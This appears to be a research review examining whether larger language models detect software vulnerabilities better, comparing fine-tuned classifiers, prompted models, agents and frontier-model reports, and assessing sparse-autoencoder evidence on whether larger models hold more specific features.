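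None of these studies tested several sizes of one fine-tuned model family on the same length, naming or formatting edit. The three sizes of StarCoder 2 would be good candidates. Comparing the effects of adding hyphens, real comments and unused variables as padding would separate the models' response to length from their responses to words and syntax, without changing what the code does.

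## Whether larger models detect vulnerabilities better

If larger models analyze code more deeply, they should detect vulnerabilities better. The two 7-billion-parameter models in Weissberg and colleagues' study did not, but that is a small sample. Other studies have found small and irregular gains from size among fine-tuned classifiers and among models that answer a prompt without further training. The gains look larger for agents, which read whole projects and use tools, though the controlled evidence comes from only a few dozen cases.

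### Fine-tuned classifiers

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned 14 models with 125 million to 34 billion parameters. They used PrimeVul, reduced to equal numbers of vulnerable and safe training functions. For the test, they collected 25,536 C and C++ functions from commits made after the models' pretraining data ended. Only 646 of these functions were vulnerable. The table shows the two families with the clearest size comparison, and two small models:

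| Model | Parameters | Vulnerable functions caught | Safe functions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | 63.8% | 25.8% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33 billion | 64.6% | 23.6% | 70.5% |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 62.9% | 23.8% | 69.5% |
| CodeLlama | 13 billion | 57.9% | 21.2% | 68.4% |
| CodeLlama | 34 billion | 51.6% | 20.2% | 65.7% |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 60.5% | 18.0% | 71.3% |
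| UniXcoder | 125 million | 58.8% | 21.6% | 68.6% |

DeepSeek-Coder improved slightly with size, CodeLlama got worse, and PDBERT beat both with a fraction of the parameters. With 646 vulnerable functions, each balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point from sampling alone, so DeepSeek-Coder's gain of 1.5 points may be chance. CodeLlama's loss of 3.8 points is less likely to be chance. A change of threshold alone doesn't explain it either, because if the scores again form two bell curves, the distance between them falls from 1.04 standard deviations at 7 billion parameters to 0.87 at 34 billion.

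Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a small dataset overwrote more of what CodeLlama had learned in pretraining. Using one learning rate for every model may also have contributed to the result. The labels limit how much any model could gain, because every function that a security fix changed counts as vulnerable in the new test set. The same rule produced many of the wrong labels in BigVul.

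Size helped more when the input included other functions. In *CTX-Coder*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 vulnerable and 10,065 safe C and C++ functions, together with related functions from the same project. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen 2.5 at two sizes, with identical settings, and averaged five runs. They counted a detection only if the model also named the right type of flaw.

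| Total code length | F1, 7 billion parameters | F1, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 lines | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| 150–299 lines | 0.458 | 0.583 |
| 300 lines or more | 0.360 | 0.545 |
| All | 0.621 | 0.684 |

Doubling the model's size added 0.02 on the shortest inputs and almost 0.19 on the longest. The larger model could be following the code from one function to the next, or it could just be better at handling long inputs. Length is a weak clue to vulnerability in this dataset, since the median is 114 lines for safe examples and 100 for those with the most common flaw. But the vulnerable functions come from old versions of the projects and the safe ones from the latest versions, so a model could also gain by recognising old code.

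How a model received the related functions mattered more than its size. The team's detector adds layers to Llama 3.1 8B that take in the related functions as vectors, and has about 10 billion parameters in total. Its F1 was 0.781, compared with 0.579 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

Larger models did little or no better in two further comparisons. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, DeepSeek-Coder reached 72.4% accuracy with 1.3 billion parameters and 70.3% with 6.7 billion. The detectors in that study read both the code and a 32-billion-parameter model's explanations of it. *SAGE* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuned models barely improved between 7 and 34 billion parameters.

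Qwen 2.5 was the only model family that improved with size by a clear margin, and only when given code from several functions. The detectors in the commit test read one function at a time. If larger models reliably analyzed code more deeply, performance should improve fairly steadily with size within each family.

### Prompted models

A prompted model hasn't trained on the dataset's labels, so it couldn't have learned the dataset's link between length and vulnerability. But its score depends heavily on how readily it answers "yes".

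Lin and Mohaisen (2025), in *From Large to Mammoth*, compared 21 models this way. They gave each model whole source files and asked whether the code was vulnerable. The Java set had 140 files before and after a repair, and the C and C++ set had 100 vulnerable and 100 safe files. These are the F1 scores in percent for four families:

| Family | Parameters | Java | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 51.6 | 22.3 |
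| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 41.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 51.9 | 23.1 |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| CodeLlama | 34 billion | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| CodeLlama | 70 billion | 33.3 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 40.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 51.1 | 23.0 |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 54.2 | 34.2 |

Gemma is the only family that improved on both sets at every step up in size. The table is poor evidence about size, though, because none of the models could do the task. Answering "vulnerable" every time would give an F1 of 66.7, more than any of them scored. Half of the Java files are vulnerable, yet in 15 of the 20 model configurations, more than half of the Java files flagged as vulnerable were not. The largest drop, for Llama 3 70B, happened mostly because the model flagged so few files. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged only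 17 of the 280 Java files, 4 of which were vulnerable.

Lin and Mohaisen found that a longer input limit helped more consistently than extra parameters. However, they measured this only on vulnerable files, where a model can score higher just by classifying more files as vulnerable.

Whether a larger model does better can depend on the prompt. Li and colleagues also prompted their larger models in eight ways, with and without worked examples, and sometimes with added information such as how data moves through the function. With each model's best prompt, DeepSeek-Coder's balanced accuracy rose from 53.1% at 6.7 billion parameters to 61.4% at 33 billion. But the larger model did better with only four of the eight prompts and worse with the rest. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) reports that prompted models with 70 billion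 parameters did no better than chance, with accuracies of 51% for Code Llama and 50% for Llama 3.

### The same lookup system with different models

Vul-RAG detects vulnerabilities in a function by comparing it with past cases. A language model first describes what the function does, and the system then retrieves similar cases from a collection built from 2,317 repaired Linux functions. For up to three cases, the model checks whether the function has the same flaw and whether it already contains the fix.

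Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026), in *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, kept this system and its collection fixed and changed only the model. They tested it on 586 fix pairs, also from Linux. The first two columns of figures come from the study, and the third follows from them:

| Model | Parameters | Both versions right | Balanced accuracy | Both versions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 24% | 54% | 16% |
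| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 8% | 51% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 24% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | 26% | 59% | 8% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 25% | 57% | 11% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 24% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 22% | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 25% | 58% | 9% |

Random guessing would get both versions right in 25% of pairs. No model in the study exceeded 29%, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step did as well as the best 32-billion-parameter models. Kaniewski and colleagues conclude that performance has plateaued, even for more capable models.

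The share of pairs with both answers right hides part of the picture, because a model can also give both versions the same answer or get both wrong. If $b$ is the share with both right, $w$ the share with both wrong and $A$ the balanced accuracy, then

$$b - w = 2A - 1.$$

For Qwen2.5-Coder, this gives $w = 0.24 - 0.08 = 0.16$ at 3 billion parameters and $0.26 - 0.18 = 0.08$ at 32 billion. When a model gave the two versions different answers, the smallest model was right about 60% of the time and the largest about 76%. So the ability to tell a flaw from its repair improved with size, even though the headline score barely changed.

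The improvement is uneven and limited to some models. The 7-billion-parameter model classified most functions as safe, and Qwen3 changed little between 4 and 30 billion parameters. The 30-billion version is a weak test of size, though, because it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. The collection of past cases may also limit the stronger models, because an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the case descriptions.

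### Flagging unusual lines

Larger models improved detection more consistently in a method that needs no vulnerability labels. *ANVIL* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) hides one line of code, has a language model fill the gap from the surrounding code, and compares the result with the original. Flawed code is rare in the pretraining data, so a line that differs from the model's prediction may contain a flaw.

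The score for each line adds up four parts: how improbable the original line was to the model, whether the model reproduced it exactly, how the model's confidence was spread over possible first tokens, and how many syntax-tree nodes the line has. The team compared model sizes on Magma, a collection of nine C and C++ projects with 138 known vulnerabilities. AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%, rose in all three families:

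| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 61.0% (0.5 billion) | 65.6% (32 billion) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 60.5% (1.3 billion) | 62.3% (33 billion) |
| CodeLlama | 63.9% (7 billion) | 66.3% (13 billion) |

The node count cannot explain the gain from size because it is the same for every model, although this code metric reached 55.6% by itself in a smaller sample from Magma. More likely, larger models have learned more about what code normally looks like. This helps a detector, but it falls short of working out what the code does. The benefit also grows slowly with size. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a 64-fold increase in parameters added less than 5 points, and most of that gain had appeared by 3 billion parameters.

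### Agents that search whole projects

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command, such as a search for every call to a function, reads the result and chooses the next command. A scaffold is the software that runs this loop and supplies the tools.

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models of different sizes in the same scaffold. The benchmark uses 184 published security advisories from 23 open-source projects. An agent receives the vulnerable version of a project and the advisory's title and description, so it has to locate a known flaw rather than discover a new one. It can read and search files but not run the program. It succeeds if it identifies both where outside input enters the program and where the flaw takes effect, each to within five lines.

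The team ran four sizes of Qwen3.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and sorted the cases by the number of steps between the two locations. The models with 2 and 4 billion parameters solved some of the easy cases and none of the others. The 9-billion model also solved one of 31 medium cases. The 27-billion model did best at every level and was the only one to solve any hard cases, with four of 31. However, the 4-billion model beat the 9-billion one on the easy cases, so larger models did not always do better.

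Ji and colleagues then combined three stronger models with three scaffolds. The table gives the number of hard cases solved, out of 31:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | MiniSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved three cases with one scaffold and seven with another. Switching models within OpenHands changed the number solved by up to five. Each model solved 11 to 15 cases in total across the table, and the totals for each scaffold span the same range. With so few cases, most of these differences could be chance. Some also have little to do with code analysis, since GLM-5.2 often returned nothing usable in OpenHands.

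Training a small model for the task can make up for a large difference in size. *Antares* (2026) presents small models trained to find the vulnerable files in a project. The 3-billion-parameter version reached a file-level F1 of 0.223, close to GPT-5.5 and higher than GLM-5.2 and other much larger open models.

### What frontier models have found in real software

The strongest results come from developers' reports on software in use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations because it judged the risk of misuse too high for a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity within weeks. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical.

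Anthropic also searched open-source software itself, and by November 2, 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, more than half of them without outside review, to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had fixed 629.

The confirmation rate is far higher than in any of the PrimeVul experiments. By the earlier estimates from F1 and balanced accuracy, only about 10% to 16% of the alarms from Weissberg and colleagues' detectors were correct. The confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with those estimates, because Anthropic sends its more serious findings for review first and pays the firms that check them. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the models missed.

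In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier objected that developers had fixed almost none of the reported flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says that maintainers need time and that publishing details before a fix would help attackers. It has since released details of many findings, along with digital fingerprints of the rest that outsiders can check later. Developers have still fixed only 12% of the reported findings, so outsiders mostly have to trust the reviewing firms on the number of confirmed flaws.

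According to Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. This supports the claim that the model is unusually capable, but simulated attacks don't measure how many flaws a model finds in ordinary code. Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of its models, so none of these results can show what extra parameters contribute.

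### Whether the progress came from tools or from models

Konrad Rieck, who co-wrote the code-metrics study, attributes recent progress less to the models' own capabilities than to the tools and environments around them, according to BIFOLD's account of the conference talk. He also questions whether vulnerability detection needs models as large as today's.

Rieck presents the point about tools as a result of the study, but the study cannot support it because its detectors used no tools. BIFOLD's account also overstates the main result by saying the 23 metrics reach 98% of the best models' "detection rate". The 98% is a ratio of F1 scores. By the earlier estimates, the classifier using the metrics detected about 28% of the vulnerable functions and UniXcoder about 40%, so the ratio of their detection rates is about 70%.

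A fair test of Rieck's claim keeps the tools fixed and changes the model. In Claude Code, the smallest Qwen3.5 model solved none of the medium or hard cases, though it should have done about as well as the largest if performance depended almost entirely on the tools. The Vul-RAG experiment is closer to Rieck's view, because replacing the model changed the results little. But that system gives the model a few retrieved descriptions and asks fixed questions about them, so a more capable model has few ways to use its greater ability.

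The Firefox results could be the best evidence that the model matters. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If Mozilla used the same tools and effort both times, the model accounts for most of that increase, but Anthropic doesn't report whether Mozilla did. The security company XBOW also described Mythos Preview as a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own benchmark. XBOW probably used the same setup for each model, though its benchmark covers attacks on websites, not finding flaws in source code.

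Rieck is right that tools matter a lot. The choice of scaffold more than doubled DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score, and Anthropic itself offers customers software that maps a codebase, runs several agents and sorts their findings. But with the same tools, a better model could still solve some hard cases when a weaker one solved none. The evidence doesn't support ranking tools above models, and their effects are hard to separate because a weak model may be unable to use a good tool.

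### Why agent results do not carry over to a fine-tuned classifier

Mythos Preview's findings don't show what CodeGen 2.5 or StarCoder 2 used in the commit test, though they may suggest that large models analyse code. A classifier and an agent do different things, even when both start from the same pretrained model.

A classifier passes a function through its layers only once. An agent can write thousands of tokens of reasoning, each of which becomes input for the next, so it can carry out far more sequential steps than the layers alone allow. Writing out steps also mattered for the small models in Vompa and Tammet's logic puzzles.

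An agent can also look up a function's callers. The safety of code like `copy_rows` depends on those callers, so a classifier that sees only the function can't reliably determine whether it is safe.

Checking can make an agent accurate even when its initial suspicions rest on simple features. Suppose an agent picks 1,000 long functions that handle outside input, 100 of which are vulnerable, and runs a test on each. If the test confirms 90 of the real flaws and wrongly confirms 9 of the 900 safe functions, the agent reports 99 functions and is right about 91% of them. Its original selection, based on little more than length, was right only 10% of the time. A high confirmation rate like Anthropic's therefore shows that the whole process works, but not that the model recognised the flaws on first reading.

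Fine-tuning also changes how a model uses what it knows. When Li and colleagues prompted CodeLlama 7B, it labeled 99.7% of the vulnerable functions and 99.9% of the safe ones as vulnerable. After fine-tuning on PrimeVul, those figures fell to 62.9% and 23.8%. The model had learned to partly separate the two groups, but it could have used any feature that lowered the training loss, including length. A model that reasons well as an agent could learn such a shortcut too if it were trained to output a single probability. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one of the Qwen3.5 models from the agent experiment as a classifier and running the commit test on it.

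## Feature dictionaries: whether larger models hold more specific features

Weissberg and colleagues based their preferred explanation on the detection scores and on the claim that "models with higher dimensionality exhibit more differentiated and specific features". If so, a large detector might respond to one library call or one project's macro where a small detector responds to the size of the code.

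The only source cited for the claim that larger models hold more specific features is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which breaks down a small language model's activations into a long list of features. It didn't vary the model's size, so it can't support the claim. Other studies did vary model size, with mixed results.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each number in a network's internal vectors is the activation of one neuron. Single neurons are often hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction, which is a particular combination of neurons, and the directions overlap. This works as long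 as only a few features are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list $h$, called the sparse code, with one number for each entry in a dictionary of features. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original vector. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the standard version as

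$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the loss

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every active entry, weighted by $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the number of active entries, which makes the code easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate. The features have no labels in advance, so a researcher must infer what an entry means from the texts that activate it.

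Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The network adds 1 to the first when the code is inside a loop, and 1 to the second when the code calls a string function such as `strlen`. A string call inside a loop then produces the vector (1, 1). Two dictionaries could both reconstruct it exactly:

| Dictionary | Active entries | Sum of the code |
|---|---|---|
| "In a loop", "string function" | Both, at 1.00 each | 2.00 |
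| The same two plus "string function in a loop" | Only the third, at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The third entry points along the diagonal, so it can replace the other two at a lower penalty. Training will therefore select it once the dictionary has room. The larger dictionary then contains a narrower entry, although the network still computes the same two quantities and adds them.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument with coloured shapes. Five general entries, for three colours and two shapes, are enough to describe every combination. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square", so that only one entry needs to be active at a time.

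### Feature splitting in a real dictionary

Bricken and colleagues found that narrower entries replaced broad ones as they enlarged the dictionary, and they called this feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 512 entries had one entry for base64 text, one with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three entries, one responds mainly to letters in base64, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Separating letters from digits helps predict the next token because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token. After a single-digit token, the next token can't begin with another digit, so the digit entry lowers the probability of digits.

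Entries for common words also split into more specific ones in larger dictionaries. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred entries that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A smaller dictionary had a single entry for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A larger one had separate entries for machine learning texts, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and for abstract algebra, which made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

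Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary summarizes more coarsely. On this view, splitting reveals distinctions that the network really makes. The different predictions after "the" are good evidence for some of these distinctions, but the loop example shows that a dictionary can also produce a narrow entry where the network has only two broad features.

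### What the citation can support

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with 512 neurons each, identical except for their random seeds. Across these experiments, only the dictionary changed in size, from 512 to 131,072 entries. They found that a larger dictionary fitted to the same small model has more specific entries.

In explaining why they chose a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues say that small models "likely have fewer 'true features' than larger models". This may well be right, but they present it as an assumption that makes the work easier, and they did not test it.

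If anything, the results weaken the explanation that Weissberg and colleagues draw from them. A layer with 512 neurons is tiny even next to the small detectors. If it contains separate features for different kinds of base64, a 125-million-parameter model such as UniXcoder can probably hold very specific features too. Having such features would then not distinguish the large detectors from the small ones, though they could still differ in how many they have or in how much the classification head uses them.

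The citation supports the idea that narrow features can affect predictions. One entry in the 4,096-entry dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this entry is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the entry's contribution from the network made its predictions of Arabic characters worse. The dictionary was trained only to reconstruct activations, without information about the network's output, so this effect is good evidence that the network uses the feature.

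According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Anthropic's 2024 follow-up used dictionaries with up to 34 million entries. It studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which is far larger than the earlier study's one-layer transformer. Because both the model and the dictionary were larger, comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size.

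### Neurons in seven sizes of one model

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) varied model size across seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all decoders trained on the same text. This range covers nearly the whole gap in size between the small and large vulnerability detectors, without the change of architecture that complicates the commit test.

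They did not use dictionaries. For each of more than 100 features, they trained linear probes that could use at most $k$ neurons, and lowered $k$ step by step from 256 to 1. If a probe with one neuron recognises French text almost perfectly, the model has something close to a dedicated French neuron. If the probe needs fifty neurons, the information is spread out. The effect of model size depended on the type of feature:

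| Feature | Neurons needed as the model grows |
|---|---|
| Programming language of a file | Fewer |
| Facts about people, such as occupation | Fewer |
| Part of speech | About the same |
| Compound words such as "social security" | About the same |
| Some of the simplest features of plain text | Sometimes more |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes that work in opposite directions. Larger models may gain dedicated neurons for rarer features, as the quantization model of scaling predicts. They may also replace one broad neuron with several narrow ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online text. This is only an illustration, and the team did not show that this neuron splits.

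Splitting makes a feature look less concentrated in this kind of test. Suppose half of all capitalised words are abbreviations, and a neuron responds to all of these and nothing else. As a detector of capital letters, it has a precision of 100% but a recall of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A probe with three neurons could classify every word correctly. But a probe would give much the same result if the model had no narrow neurons and instead stored "capital letters" in superposition across three neurons that also respond to other things. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check whether the three neurons are active on the same words or on different ones.

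Many features also stayed unchanged or gained and lost dedicated neurons without a clear pattern. The study therefore supports a weaker claim than Weissberg and colleagues make. Some features become more specific as a model grows, but not as a general rule.

The features that became more concentrated are relevant to vulnerability detection because most of them identify the kind of text. For instance, one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on the keyword `return` only in Go code. If large code models have similarly sharp features for particular projects or file types, they could use these as shortcuts. None of the features in the study represented anything like a missing bounds check, so the results don't show whether larger models also get better at representing flaws.

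Single neurons also mattered much less in the largest model. Gurnee and colleagues found that switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so other neurons probably carry much of the same information. A large detector could likewise depend on function length through many neurons, each with a small effect, and still respond to length as strongly as a small detector does.

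### Moving a dictionary to a larger model

A dictionary can also be used to compare models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took pairs of models from the same family, such as GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each pair, they trained one linear map from the smaller model's vectors to the larger model's, and another in the opposite direction. To apply the smaller model's dictionary to the larger model, they mapped the larger model's vector into the smaller model's space, encoded and decoded it with the dictionary, and mapped the result back.

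Much of the content was shared. In the Pythia pair, a new dictionary for the larger model needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance when its training started from the transferred dictionary. But the smaller model's vectors lacked some of the larger model's content. On ordinary web text, GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium a loss of 2.77. Starting the computation in the small model and finishing it in the medium one gave a loss of 3.08, no better than the small model alone.

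The team then asked which features carry over. They took sentences such as "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and had a language model write new ones with the same structure but different content, such as "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified dictionary entries that were active in every version of a sentence as structural (an entry for the last comma in a list would be one) and all others as semantic.

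In the GPT-2 pair, structural entries mostly kept their role in the larger model, while semantic entries tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues say this supports the idea that larger models could use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while features for basic structure stay similar.

This would fit Weissberg and colleagues' suggestion quite well. Many code metrics describe structure, so a larger detector might still have features for loops and nesting, but add narrower ones for particular libraries or file formats.

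However, the experiment can't directly show features that exist only in GPT-2 medium, because the dictionary came from GPT-2 small and the linear map only reaches directions that correspond to something in that smaller model. Semantic entries that transfer badly may have split into narrower features, or the larger model may store the same meaning in a way that a linear map misses. GPT-2 medium is also only about three times the size of GPT-2 small, whereas the two groups of vulnerability detectors differ in size by a factor of more than fifty.

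### Narrow entries that the dictionary creates

If we fitted one dictionary to a small model and another to a large one, the counts of specific entries would be hard to interpret, because the number and content of the entries depend heavily on the dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with about 131,000 entries on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their features. Finding many different entries in a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ. Bricken and colleagues had found better agreement, with a median correlation of 0.72 between each entry and its closest match in a dictionary for the second transformer. Their dictionary was far smaller, and it used an older design that Paulo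 and Belrose found to be more stable.

A dictionary can also make a broad feature look narrower than it is. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which can occur when one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Training penalizes active entries, so activating both entries for every pig adds to the penalty. The penalty is lower if the "mammal" entry is active for every mammal except pigs and the "pig" entry represents both features. For example, an entry for words that start with S might work on 95% of such words and fail on the others for no apparent reason.

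The same could happen with code. A detector might have a general feature for functions that copy memory, but a large dictionary could split it into separate entries for `memcpy`, `strcpy`, and all other ways to copy memory. Someone reading this dictionary might conclude that the detector recognises only particular function names.

Karvonen and colleagues tested how such problems change with dictionary size. They trained over 200 dictionaries of seven designs, most with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 entries. One test uses a classifier meant to recognise people's professions that has also learned to use gender, because the two are correlated in its training data. The researchers set the 20 entries most closely linked to gender to zero. If these entries contain all the model's information about gender, the classifier can no longer use the shortcut, and its accuracy on professions rises.

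On Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, removing 20 dictionary entries worked less well with larger dictionaries in most designs, although larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better and had entries that were easier to interpret. Absorption also got worse. The decline in removal performance remained when the team varied the number of removed entries from 5 to 500, which suggests that it did not occur just because 20 entries are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The team thinks the likely cause is splitting, which spreads one concept over many entries.

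Matryoshka dictionaries were the exception and generally got better at removing the shortcut as they grew. In this design, the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the vector without the rest, which forces some entries to stay general. Since the model was the same, the other designs were at least partly responsible for scattering "gender" over many narrow entries.

A single shortcut in a vulnerability detector could therefore show up as many specific features. Even if a large dictionary has no entry for function length, the detector may still use length, represented in small parts across dozens of entries.

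Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe how this could come about for a quantity that varies continuously. They treat training as a problem of sharing out $N$ entries between the features in a network. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ entries, the best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

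where $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss on that feature. A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one entry. But a feature whose values lie on a circle can use dozens, because each entry can cover a short arc and every extra entry lowers the loss a little. If the feature is common, the dictionary may gain more by cutting the arcs finer than by adding an entry for something rare. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

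Function length is continuous, so a dictionary might have one entry for functions of about 100 tokens, another for about 200, and so on. It is not yet known whether this happens in real networks. In some of the experiments on artificial data, where the strength of a feature varied as well as its direction, the loss stopped falling once the dictionary had a few entries.

### Whether the number of features levels off

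If features kept splitting as dictionaries grew, the number of features counted in a model would only reflect the size of the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) compares this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter, and looks for conditions under which the count stabilizes.

They count features in a way that gives less weight to entries that hardly do anything. If $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of all activation in the dictionary, the effective number of features is

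$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Four entries with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, the count is about 1.2.

The test used a small network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three artificial tasks that each depend on four bits. The dictionaries ranged from half as many entries as neurons to sixteen times as many. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or more but kept rising when $\lambda$ was 0.01. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 suppressed the features altogether.

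This helps answer the worry that all splitting is arbitrary, but a network with 64 neurons is far smaller than a code model. A stable count also doesn't guarantee that the entries match the features the network computes. In the example with the loop and the string function, the count would level off once the dictionary contained an entry for "string function in a loop", even though the network never treats that combination as a single feature.

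Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed with the same settings. Using the same settings may still not be enough when the models differ greatly in size. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated their tests on Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka design lost the advantage at removing shortcuts that it had on Gemma 2 2B. They attribute this to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions less well. A low score on a test that relies on those concepts can therefore be due to either the model or the dictionary.

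### Narrow features can still be shallow

Overall, it is plausible that larger models have more specific features, and the results from Pythia and GPT-2 give it some support. But this would not decide between the two explanations for the near-zero R². How specific a feature is and how much analysis it requires are separate questions:

| | Readable by counting or matching | Requires working out what the code does |
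|---|---|---|
| Broad | The function is long | The function can write past the end of a buffer |
| Narrow | The function's name begins with `png_` | The function uses the result of `realloc` without checking that it succeeded |

Weissberg and colleagues' explanation requires features from the lower left of this table, while deeper analysis would produce features from the right-hand column. Finding more narrow features in large models would fit either possibility.

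The best-documented narrow features are mostly shallow. For example, a dictionary feature for "the" in texts about algebra depends only on one word and the topic. Similarly, the neuron for `return` in Go depends only on one keyword and the programming language. The 23 metrics would also miss features like these.

A feature can also seem to require more complex computation than it does. The third base64 feature in the study by Bricken and colleagues responds to strings that decode to readable text, but the one-layer transformer can pick out these strings without decoding them, probably because it has learned which fragments are common in encoded text. The first clue to the feature's meaning was its strong response to one such fragment, the token `ICAgICAg`, which is six spaces encoded in base64. A feature in a code model that responds to functions with buffer overflows could likewise depend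 on fragments that are common in such functions.

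## Feature dictionaries applied to bug and vulnerability detection

Two teams have used sparse autoencoders to detect faulty code, and both report better scores than they got with ordinary fine-tuning. Neither team checked whether its features respond to anything besides code size, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how deeply a model analyses the code.

### Sparse features in buggy Java functions

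Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, took two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and did not fine-tune either. They used existing dictionaries for every layer, with 24,576 entries per layer for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma. Their data consisted of Java functions before and after a repair, from three collections:

| Collection | Source of the bugs | Pairs | F1 |
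|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 17 open-source projects | 488 | 0.76 (GPT-2 Small) |
| GitBug-Java | Commits from 2023 in 55 projects | 90 | 0.89 (Gemma 2B) |
| HumanEval | Bugs that researchers inserted | 162 | 0.67 (Gemma 2B) |

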